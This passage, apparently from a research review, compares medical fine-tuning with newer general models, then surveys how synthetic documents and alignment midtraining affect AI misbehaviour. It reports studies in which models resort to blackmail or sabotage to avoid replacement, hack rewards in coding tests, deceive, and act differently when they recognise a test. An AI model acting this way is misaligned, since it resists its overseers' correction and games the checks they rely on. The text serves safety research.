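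Warner and colleagues contradict Jeong and colleagues more directly, using newer English-language models. Their main score is a win rate, based on how often a model does better than the others across the benchmarks. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for its general counterpart, Gemma 3 27B. A 4-billion-parameter version improved from 0.321 to 0.378. For a third model, AntAngelMed, they report a rise from 0.517 to 0.552 in the text, but their table lists 0.487 and 0.489, which is almost no gain.

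Warner and colleagues call the models medically fine-tuned, so their results concern medical training in general and can't isolate the effect of continued pretraining. They also chose one prompt for each benchmark, not for each model. Their more forgiving grading may explain part of the disagreement with Jeong and colleagues, whose exact matching penalised badly formatted answers. The newer models may also have had better training.

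Medical fine-tuning doesn't always help, even with medical language. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares UltraMedical, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model, with its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. UltraMedical did worse on both and was more overconfident about specialist terms. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better in daily clinical practice.

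### Specialised models and newer general ones

A specialised model keeps most of the weaknesses of the model it started from, while other developers continue to release better general models. According to Faroz, the 2023 finance model BloombergGPT had 50 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 708 billion tokens, about half of them financial. It achieved state-of-the-art results on financial tasks at the time, but Bloomberg would have had to repeat much of that work to benefit from later advances in general training.

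In medicine, later general models have overtaken specialised ones. By the time of Jeong and colleagues' extended study, the general Llama-3-8B ranked above Meditron-70B, which was built on Llama 2, on a public leaderboard of medical tests, despite having about a ninth as many parameters. BioMistral, which beat its own starting model more consistently than the other specialised models did, averaged 43.6% on the German tests, while a later general version of Mistral-7B averaged 49.7%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to BioMistral because its training text was mostly English.

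More recent results are closer. Warner and colleagues compared Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter medical reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, with Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of similar size.

| Model | Win rate on questions with checkable answers | Win rate on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 (medical) | 0.552 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (general) | 0.559 | 0.413 |

The general model leads very slightly on checkable questions, and the medical model leads by more on open-ended tasks. But language models graded the open-ended answers, and Doll and colleagues' results suggest that such graders may partly reward a medical style. Two large general models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, had the best scores on both kinds of task.

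A larger general model is another alternative to training. In the German study, the 24-billion-parameter model averaged 71.9% without further training, compared with 65.3% for the best specialised 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model nearly matched it on anatomy and clinical knowledge but was far behind on MedQA. A smaller specialised model may still be the right choice for a hospital that has to run everything on its own limited hardware.

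For public subjects such as medicine, an owner should therefore include the newest general model they can run as a baseline before paying for any training. No general model will learn facts in a private manual, such as the Tarn Valley seal interval, from public text, so for private material the test should compare the trained model with the newer model using the search tool.

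## Why developers write small corpora about AI misbehaviour

AI developers also train models on small corpora, but they write the documents themselves, usually with a language model's help, and mainly want to change how the model behaves. Many of the documents describe AI systems facing a temptation, such as a chance to prevent their own shutdown. Developers write them because safety training can't cover every situation. In situations it doesn't cover, a model may fall back on behaviour it learned in pretraining, perhaps from stories about hostile AI. Anthropic's experiments are fairly good evidence that safety training misses some situations, but weaker evidence that the model's behaviour in them comes from stories.

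### Gaps in safety training

In safety training, developers show a model good responses to difficult requests, or reward it for producing them, and hope that it will also behave well in situations the examples don't cover. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* identifies two ways this can fail. The examples may come from too narrow a range of situations, or they may be compatible with more than one motive. The paper illustrates the second with an invented job in which a model picks one of five ships for a trading run. If the cheapest ship in every example is also the one a charter of rules requires, the examples can't teach the model whether to follow the charter or save money.

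Safety training on a narrow range of situations causes trouble when a model meets a different kind. Suppose the water company gives a model access to the company's email so that it can order pump parts. The model's safety training consisted of conversations in which people asked for things like bomb-making instructions. The model reads that a manager plans to replace it, and then finds a message in which the same manager admits taking a bribe. It has to decide what to do without having seen a similar example in its safety training.

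In such a gap, the model may fall back on its pretraining prior, the tendencies it learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* uses the narrower term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned behaviour (which follows the developer's intentions) and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character, such as an AI assistant. For example, a base model given the water company's emails might continue them with an AI that reports the bribe 60% of the time, ignores it 30% and uses it for blackmail 10%. Safety training on unrelated chats could leave those proportions largely unchanged. A developer can add chats closer to the situation, or train on documents that change the proportions directly.

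### Self-fulfilling misalignment

If models learn to predict how AI behaves from text about AI, writing about dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (March 2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued that training a model to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale before an AI company tried them on a large one. He later added that developers should intervene on AI training, not on human conversations.

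Models can adopt behaviour that their training data only describes. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model whose fine-tuning data included the statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. It had apparently combined the two statements and applied them to itself. A model trained on many statements that AI systems resist shutdown could similarly come to resist shutdown.

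Something like this may have happened during the training of Claude 4. According to the model's system card, which Transformer quotes, the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. Turner thinks the mechanism is probably real, but he told Transformer that the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical". He notes that AI misbehaviour often looks like what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, but they may simply have been correct, or researchers may mostly find the kinds of misbehaviour they look for.

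*Alignment Pretraining* tested the effect of ordinary text more directly by comparing a model pretrained on web text with one pretrained on the same text without most of its discussion of AI. On two-option questions about what an AI should do, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the other model 31%. Random choice would give 50%, so the unfiltered model chose the aligned action only slightly more often than chance. The filter removed more than 9% of the pretraining text, including passages about menacing non-human characters other than AIs, so the experiment can't show how much stories about AI contributed to the difference.

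Sceptics doubt that pretraining text matters much in a finished model. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude behaves mostly like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. The post discusses an Anthropic experiment in which fine-tuning Claude on documents about Claude cheating on tasks made it more likely to cheat. But fine-tuning makes documents far more prominent than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus, and later training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

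This is a good argument against the idea that stories determine a model's whole character, but it is weaker against the coverage argument, which is about situations that later training missed. Some of Turner's readers also objected that a sufficiently capable AI would work out for itself that deception is useful, whatever it had read. If they are right, better documents would mainly help with earlier, less capable systems.

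### Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude 4

Anthropic's interest in these documents grew out of a simulation. In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent that handles a fictional company's email. In the main version, Alex has instructions to serve American interests. The emails reveal that a new executive is having an affair and plans to replace Alex that day with a system that has different goals. The scenario discourages honest ways of preventing the replacement, for example by making the chief executive unreachable.

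Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4o in 15% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Models behaved well in a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, and Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use. This wide range suggests that pretraining text can't be the whole explanation, since all of these models were presumably trained on a great deal of fiction about AI.

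Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training on other tasks might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap that the pretraining prior filled. They now think the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chats without tools, whereas Alex can send emails.

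Several results support this diagnosis. In Kutasov and colleagues' shorter account, a small-scale version of the company's post-training, focused on safety data, lowered the rate of misconduct only slightly before progress stopped. So this training didn't cause the behaviour, but it did little to remove it. The result is weaker evidence about possible side effects of training on other tasks, because the small-scale version didn't focus on them.

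In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and, under an unfamiliar name, acts less like the character that safety training created and more like AI characters in general. It still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

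One earlier result fits this account less well. When Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether the situation was a test, Claude misbehaved more often in the runs where it said the situation was real. A model that was playing along with a story might have misbehaved less often in those runs.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts (the developer's or company's standing instructions) to their training chats. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Misconduct in the tests still fell slightly faster during training. This supports the coverage argument, but the experiment changed the tools and system prompts together, so it can't separate their effects.

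### Near-copies of the test and advice to users

The most obvious way to fill a gap is to train on examples of the missing situation. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to their tests, each giving an AI a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI didn't use the unethical method. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

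| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

About 10,000 examples of the right action in almost the same situation made surprisingly little difference. To get better reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt while Claude was writing the responses, then deleted them before training. The instructions told Claude, for example, to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty. The AI in these examples still did the right thing, but was more likely to discuss its values as it did so. In one example written without the instructions, the AI mostly analysed its task before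 declining to sabotage a competitor. In an example written with them, the AI listed its ethical obligations and proposed raising its concerns through proper channels.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises them. In one chat, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and explains why people should make that decision. Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of such chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. Their introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, but later figures imply about 1%. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment.

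These results suggest that showing a model the right action in a situation is not enough to prepare it for that situation, and that a model can apply reasoning learned from ordinary conversations when it acts alone with tools. Developers may therefore not need an example of every situation where a model might misbehave if their examples explain why some actions are better than others.

However, better writing probably explains much of the advice data's efficiency. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues don't report rewriting the near-copies this way, so the 28-fold difference in tokens reflects the quality of the responses as well as the choice of situation.

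The advice also targeted the problem that the tests measure, although the situations in it were new. To produce it, Kutasov and colleagues first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution.

These examples were all chats, so they can't show whether documents would work too. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents next because they thought the advice had worked by teaching ethical reasoning, and documents could explain the constitution at greater length. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail, though OpenAI's first trial of invented AI scenarios had little effect on results in its more realistic tests.

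### Three ways these datasets are restricted

These datasets usually have few tokens, cover only selected topics and exclude the situations used in the tests. Developers impose these limits for different reasons, and not every dataset has all three.

The table gives the sizes of the main datasets, with the two sets of chats for comparison. Anthropic calls its training on documents "synthetic document fine-tuning", while others call theirs "alignment midtraining". Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the two are mechanically equivalent.

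| Study | Content | Type | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | Chats | 3 million |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Stories about an AI that follows the constitution | Documents | 14 million |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Stories about an AI with good "mental health" | Documents | 30 million |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Near-copies of the tests | Chats | 30 and 85 million |
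| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussion of the constitution, with some stories | Documents | Over 300 million |
| OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* | Scenarios in which an AI behaves well, or badly | Documents | 340 million of each |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Scenarios in which an AI behaves well, or badly | Documents | 500 million of each in midtraining |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | Rules or profit motives for dispatching ships | Documents | 1 million to 1 billion |

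Even the larger sets are small compared with pretraining corpora, and cost is one reason to keep them small. In Anthropic's document pipeline, Claude drafts each document with the whole constitution in the prompt, then another copy of Claude reviews and rewrites it. Smaller sets also make it cheaper to try several versions, and Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants of a dataset as one of the most important parts of their work.

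Developers can also add a small set of documents late, to a model they already have. Each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of H100 processor time, but adding the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of the run, produced most of the benefit. OpenAI chose midtraining because changes at that stage are easier to test for problems than changes to pretraining, which makes developers more likely to adopt them. Adding documents late also limits the amount of text. The 500 million tokens in *Alignment Pretraining* were about 1% of its midtraining data, and the full pretraining runs used another 5 billion.

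Developers write text on these topics themselves because suitable natural text is scarce. The internet has plenty of writing about AI in general, but probably much less about an AI assistant that turns down an opportunity for misconduct and explains why. There is no existing literature on a company's own statement of values until the company publishes it. A narrow topic can also make an experiment easier to interpret. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used a fictional world of trading ships so that associations from earlier training wouldn't affect the results.

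If a corpus leaves out the test situations, the tests can still show how a model behaves in situations it was not trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test situations. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. They also report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on that test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because the model was trained on near-copies of the test situations.

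Training on tests may also teach a model to recognise them, and it may then behave better in tests than in real use. Transformer reported that Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, found that Sonnet 4 inferred it was being tested less than 10% of the time in some evaluations, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it more than 80% of the time. Redwood thought the likely cause was exposure to misalignment tests during training.

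Researchers can leave test situations out of the corpus to different degrees. The stories from Kutasov and colleagues were not specifically about blackmail or the other test situations. *Alignment Pretraining* used documents written for 2,671 of its test questions but none for another 1,503, to compare the two groups.

Developers also need new tests as models improve on the old ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but that searching through new simulated scenarios still uncovered serious misconduct in frontier models.

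## Training on invented scenarios of AI behaviour

Documents about AI systems behaving well can greatly change a small model's choices, at least on multiple-choice questions about similar situations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers at Geodesic Research and elsewhere used such documents to reduce a model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and much of the improvement survived post-training. When OpenAI trained a larger model on some of the same documents and then taught it to reason, the documents still made a difference on similar questions, but not consistently in chats or agent tasks. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell which difference matters most.

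### One question and its documents

The Geodesic researchers started with published writing about AI safety, including company blogs, podcast transcripts and AI 2027, a fictional account of how AI might develop. They gave the texts to Claude Opus 4.5, which turned the risks in them into questions with two possible actions. One passage in AI 2027 is about an AI that has to build its own successor. In the question based on it, an AI is designing the model that will replace it and must choose between two approaches:

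- The aligned choice is to give the successor the goals in the developers' official specification, even though the AI's own preferences may then be lost.
- The misaligned choice is to make the successor loyal to the AI's own values, while making it look aligned to evaluators.

As in this example, the misaligned action usually offers something that would help with almost any goal, such as survival, resources or freedom from oversight. Claude wrote 2,671 questions from these texts and another 1,503 from a textbook on AI safety.

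For each of the 2,671 questions, language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about 2,800 in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. A document for the successor question might be a news report about a model that trained its replacement to follow the specification. In total there are nearly 15 million documents, with about 11 billion tokens. Generating one billion of those tokens cost about $500. The collection has no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

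They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that every model would be familiar with the test format. They trained one model on the ordinary data and another on the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus the aligned documents for one model and the misaligned documents for the other. These added documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.

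### What the base models chose

Small models often choose whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in eight ways, using four layouts and both orders of the options. The table shows the average share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (unfiltered) | 45% | 40% |
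| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it was almost as large on questions that no documents covered. The misaligned documents had a much smaller effect, and only on questions they covered. Even the model trained on misaligned documents had no overall preference for misconduct.

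The result for the textbook questions is encouraging, but those questions are similar to the others. The same model wrote both sets in the same format, and both cover subjects such as deception and power-seeking. A model could do well on either set by learning a simple rule, such as choosing the action that gives up an advantage or informs the humans in charge. The better option is also easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

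Filtering helped less than adding aligned documents, and the filter also removed harmless text, such as a news report about a university discussion of military AI ethics. On a personality questionnaire, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance, which the researchers think reflects a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

Combining the two approaches reduced misaligned choices from 9% to 4% in the base model, but after post-training the combination was only about two points better than aligned documents alone. The researchers conclude that this small benefit doesn't justify the effort of filtering or the risk of losing useful text. They suggest that the aligned documents work better because many describe an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, whereas filtered text rarely contains such decisions.

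### Adding the documents late

The researchers also compared three schedules for adding the documents. The first spread 5.5 billion tokens of them through pretraining and midtraining. The second used only the 500 million tokens in midtraining. The third continued pretraining the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them documents and half replayed midtraining data.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference tuning on about 270,000 pairs of responses. The last column of the table gives results with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. All the figures are for questions with matching documents.

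| Documents | When added | Misaligned choices, base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned | Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned | Final billion tokens | 73.5% | 42.6% |

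In the base models, documents had more effect when they came later in training. Aligned documents in the final billion tokens almost eliminated misaligned choices, with less than a tenth as many document tokens as the first schedule. This result is useful to anyone starting from an existing base model, because the third schedule is ordinary continued pretraining with 50% replay.

Post-training reduced the advantage of adding documents late. Without a system prompt, the model that had aligned documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the final-stage model, 24.2% for the midtraining-only model and 34.9% for the model with no documents. Midtraining alone therefore produced about half of the full benefit without the system prompt, and about four-fifths with it. The final stage used the same number of document tokens as midtraining, but at a much higher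 concentration and closer to post-training, which may be why more of its effect lasted.

Post-training made some of the best models worse. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter. Their documents were about an AI deceiving people or seeking power, while the safety examples in post-training mostly taught the model to refuse dangerous or offensive requests from users.

When the misaligned documents were included throughout training, the model was better behaved after post-training than one trained without them. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. But when the documents came late in training, the finished model behaved worse than the one trained without them, so any benefit seems to depend on timing.

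The effect of the aligned documents mostly lasted through further training on unrelated tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python problems and multiple-choice questions, and each model mostly kept the rate of misaligned choices it had after post-training.

The aligned documents reduced general ability slightly. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout training, and to 47% when they came late. Some individual scores fell further, such as everyday physical reasoning, which went from 66% to 55%. Cost limited the study to one training run per model, so it is unclear how much of this is normal variation.

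With the same system prompt, the released model OLMo 2 7B made misaligned choices 8% of the time and OLMo 3 7B 13% of the time, although neither trained on Geodesic's documents. Both are about the same size as Geodesic's models but much more capable at tasks such as school mathematics. The improvement from 33.5% to 9.3% therefore partly reflects a weak starting point, and better ordinary training might have achieved much of it.

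### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, described in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user went on to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) lists seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, that did not show this effect. It also notes that the misalignment rate in the original work was 20% on one set of questions but only 6% on a larger set chosen in advance.

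The Geodesic researchers tested whether their documents protected models against harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their four main models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures made a model consistently more resistant. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on the aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

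The aligned documents changed the model's default behaviour but didn't stop later training from changing it again. This matters because developers can accidentally reward bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, for example, a model may learn reward hacking, where it earns the reward by exploiting a flaw in the tests instead of solving the problem.

Researchers have since tried documents written to prevent emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token to stand for a special test mode. Their documents, 300 million tokens in total, described AI systems that misbehave in this mode for the sake of safety research but behave well otherwise. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on the documents and an equal amount of replay data, then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with a system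 prompt that put it in the test mode.

Without that prompt at test time, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompt but no documents. Across six broader tests, misalignment averaged 17% instead of 41%. But the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts that resembled the training prompt could also bring the bad behaviour back. A simpler method called inoculation prompting, which tells the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice, worked at least as well without any documents.

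Jose and Stastny had less success with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, along with an equal amount of general text. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when an opponent argued against it. But after reinforcement learning taught it to exploit faulty coding tests, it was more misaligned than models that had learned the same tricks without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Inoculation prompting again prevented the problem.

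In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the models did adopt those views after learning to cheat. The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an existing one, such as the one between cheating and being a bad AI. Their results also suggest that asking a model about its beliefs is a poor way to predict how later training will affect it.

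### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of Geodesic's documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had released in 2025. It trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents, both without replay. A third copy had no extra training.

All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. The copies performed about equally well on tests of science and programming, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results.

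| Tests | What they measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic's questions | Choices between an aligned and a misaligned action | Best with aligned documents and worst with misaligned ones; smaller gaps on the textbook questions |
| Seven chat tests | Compliance with OpenAI's model spec, deception, blackmail and other behaviour | Both sets of documents as good as no documents or better; no consistent difference between the two sets |
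| Agent tests | Covert rule-breaking, and cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

Even on Geodesic's questions, the differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies mostly chose the aligned action. The chat tests were much less like the documents. In one, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations that tended to provoke deception, had the model write the next reply, and used another model to check the first model's reasoning for deception.

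The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents clearly differed on only two chat tests. The first did better in a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a benchmark that tests concern for people's long-term well-being in difficult situations. In the agent tests, training on aligned documents led to the best results on falsified logs and collusion between agents, but the worst on checking a long document.

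Reinforcement learning had a more consistent effect than the documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as this training continued, even though none of it was about safety. OpenAI concludes that the aligned documents did not meaningfully improve the model's alignment. But it made only one run of each kind, so some of the differences between individual tests may be due to chance.

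### Why the results differ

Test format can explain only part of the disagreement. A model that has read thousands of accounts of an AI choosing between two actions is well prepared for a question that offers two actions. In an ordinary chat, it has to notice that there is a choice to make and think of the good option itself. The effect largely disappeared when OpenAI moved from two-option questions to chats and agent tasks. But the chats also covered situations less like those in the training documents, so the change in format may not be the only cause.

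Distance from the training documents probably matters whatever the format. OpenAI's gap shrank on the textbook questions, which have the same format as the others but no matching documents. The aligned documents did help on the blackmail test, which isn't in Geodesic's format but involves a typical subject of the documents, an AI under threat of replacement. Against this, the aligned documents improved the answers of Geodesic's models almost as much on the textbook questions as on the rest. Those models may have learned a general rule for such questions, which would have helped less in a model that already answered most of them well.

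This difference in starting points also makes the role of model size unclear. OpenAI's model made few misaligned choices even without any documents, so it had little room to improve on Geodesic's questions. This explanation is more likely than larger models responding less to such training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that documents about the shipping charter did not change the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose, but did change the behaviour of models with 12 to 110 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' method worked at 120 billion parameters but not reliably at larger or smaller sizes, which looks more like sensitivity to training settings than a trend with size.

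Post-training is one of the more convincing explanations. Geodesic used supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning directly, using jobs in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same choice. After supervised fine-tuning, a model midtrained on the charter followed it about 34 points more often than a control model when the two conflicted. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still made the profitable choice.

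Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, since some of the benefit of Anthropic's documents about its constitution survived it. The content of post-training may matter more than the method. The same study found that a model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time after fine-tuning on 8,192 ambiguous examples. When 2% of those examples favoured profit instead, the rate fell to 13%. OpenAI's reasoning training may have rewarded some habits that contradict the documents, such as passing a test by any available means, though it wasn't designed to.

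The amount of data is a weaker explanation. OpenAI used about two-thirds as many document tokens as Geodesic's late schedules, which was enough to change the answers to Geodesic's questions. Geodesic's models also came close to their final rates early in midtraining, before they had seen most of the documents. More text about the same 2,671 situations would probably do little for other kinds of situations.

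A different kind of document might help more, but longer stories don't seem to for small models. Geodesic tried 5,219 public-domain tales with a kind AI added, including a version of Huckleberry Finn in which Huck has an AI companion. The tales totalled 881 million tokens, compared with 500 million in the usual midtraining set, but reduced misaligned choices much less. Much of each story was plot and scenery, and few of the AI's decisions resembled those in the test. The stories might have improved behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

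OpenAI may also have added its documents too late. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person comments by an AI with good values into about a tenth of its pretraining documents. It trained other models on the same comments only during midtraining. At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the models given the comments in pretraining made far fewer misaligned choices in dilemmas that the training had never targeted, while those given them only in midtraining did no better than models without the comments. Starting early gave an advantage of about 4 points in a smaller, shorter run and 19 points in this one.

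Geodesic's results suggest that adding documents late works nearly as well, but its questions were much closer to its documents. Late training may be enough for familiar situations and for some kinds of safety. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, for instance, midtraining alone made models at least as resistant to attempts to get around their safeguards as early training did. They also found that the benefits shrank when post-training didn't reinforce the same persona, and OpenAI didn't try to reinforce it in post-training.

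OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misconduct make the subject more salient to the model, whether or not the AI in them misbehaves. Later training could then teach good behaviour more efficiently. This would explain why both sets of documents improved some chat results. It also fits Geodesic's finding that misaligned documents led to better behaviour after post-training when the model saw them throughout. But misaligned documents added late made Geodesic's models worse, and OpenAI also added its documents late. Salience might still explain the chat results, but the AI's actions in the documents clearly affect results on questions that resemble those documents.

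Distance from the documents and the content of post-training seem the most likely causes. The later experiments can't confirm this or rule it out, because O'Brien, Minder, Jose and their colleagues all changed the documents as well as the models, and so did *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. None of them repeated Geodesic's comparison at a larger scale.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

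Researchers could separate most of these explanations by training four copies of one base model on different text. The first would train on documents that show aligned AI behaviour, and the second on documents that show misaligned behaviour. The third would train on neutral documents, which discuss the same risks at the same length but never describe what an AI chose to do. The fourth would train on an equal amount of general text.

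The tests would present each situation as a choice between two actions, as an open question and as a task for an agent with tools. Half the situations would have matching documents, and the other half would come from unrelated subjects. For the successor question, the agent might be given a realistic training configuration to edit, which it could change to favour its own values. The researchers would run all the tests before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

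| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Test format | The gap between aligned and misaligned documents disappears when the same situation becomes an open question or an agent task |
| Distance from training | The gap disappears for unrelated situations, even with two options |
| Post-training | The gap is present in all three forms at first but disappears after reinforcement learning |
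| Salience | Neutral documents improve behaviour as much as aligned ones |
| Model size | The gap shrinks in a larger model, even on questions that both models often get wrong before training |
| Amount or kind of data | More documents, or documents of another kind, restore a gap that had disappeared |

Each version would need several training runs, because one run isn't enough to tell whether a difference of a few points is real. That would be expensive with a model the size of OpenAI's, but if OpenAI kept its checkpoints, it could do a useful part of the experiment without training anything new. It could test the models before and after reinforcement learning on O'Brien and colleagues' open-ended version of Geodesic's 4,174 questions. This would show whether the effect persists when the format changes but the situations stay the same, and whether reinforcement learning removes it.

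## Training on documents that explain intended values

The scenarios in the Geodesic and OpenAI experiments showed what a well-behaved AI does. Other documents explain what a developer wants from its model and why, in the hope that the model will behave well in situations no example covers. In tests where an AI agent faces replacement, training on such documents has greatly reduced misconduct, especially when the model also trained on chats that demonstrate the same values. The reduction lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, but it is much less certain that it would last through long training aimed only at capabilities.

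### Model spec midtraining

Example chats, like the ambiguous shipping jobs, are often compatible with more than one motive. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, try to settle the motive in advance by training the model on documents that give the intended reason. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer writes a model spec that describes the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
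2. A language model writes a varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. The model being trained learns from these documents with the ordinary next-token loss, normally as a base model and before any chat training.
4. Supervised fine-tuning on chats then demonstrates behaviour that fits the spec.

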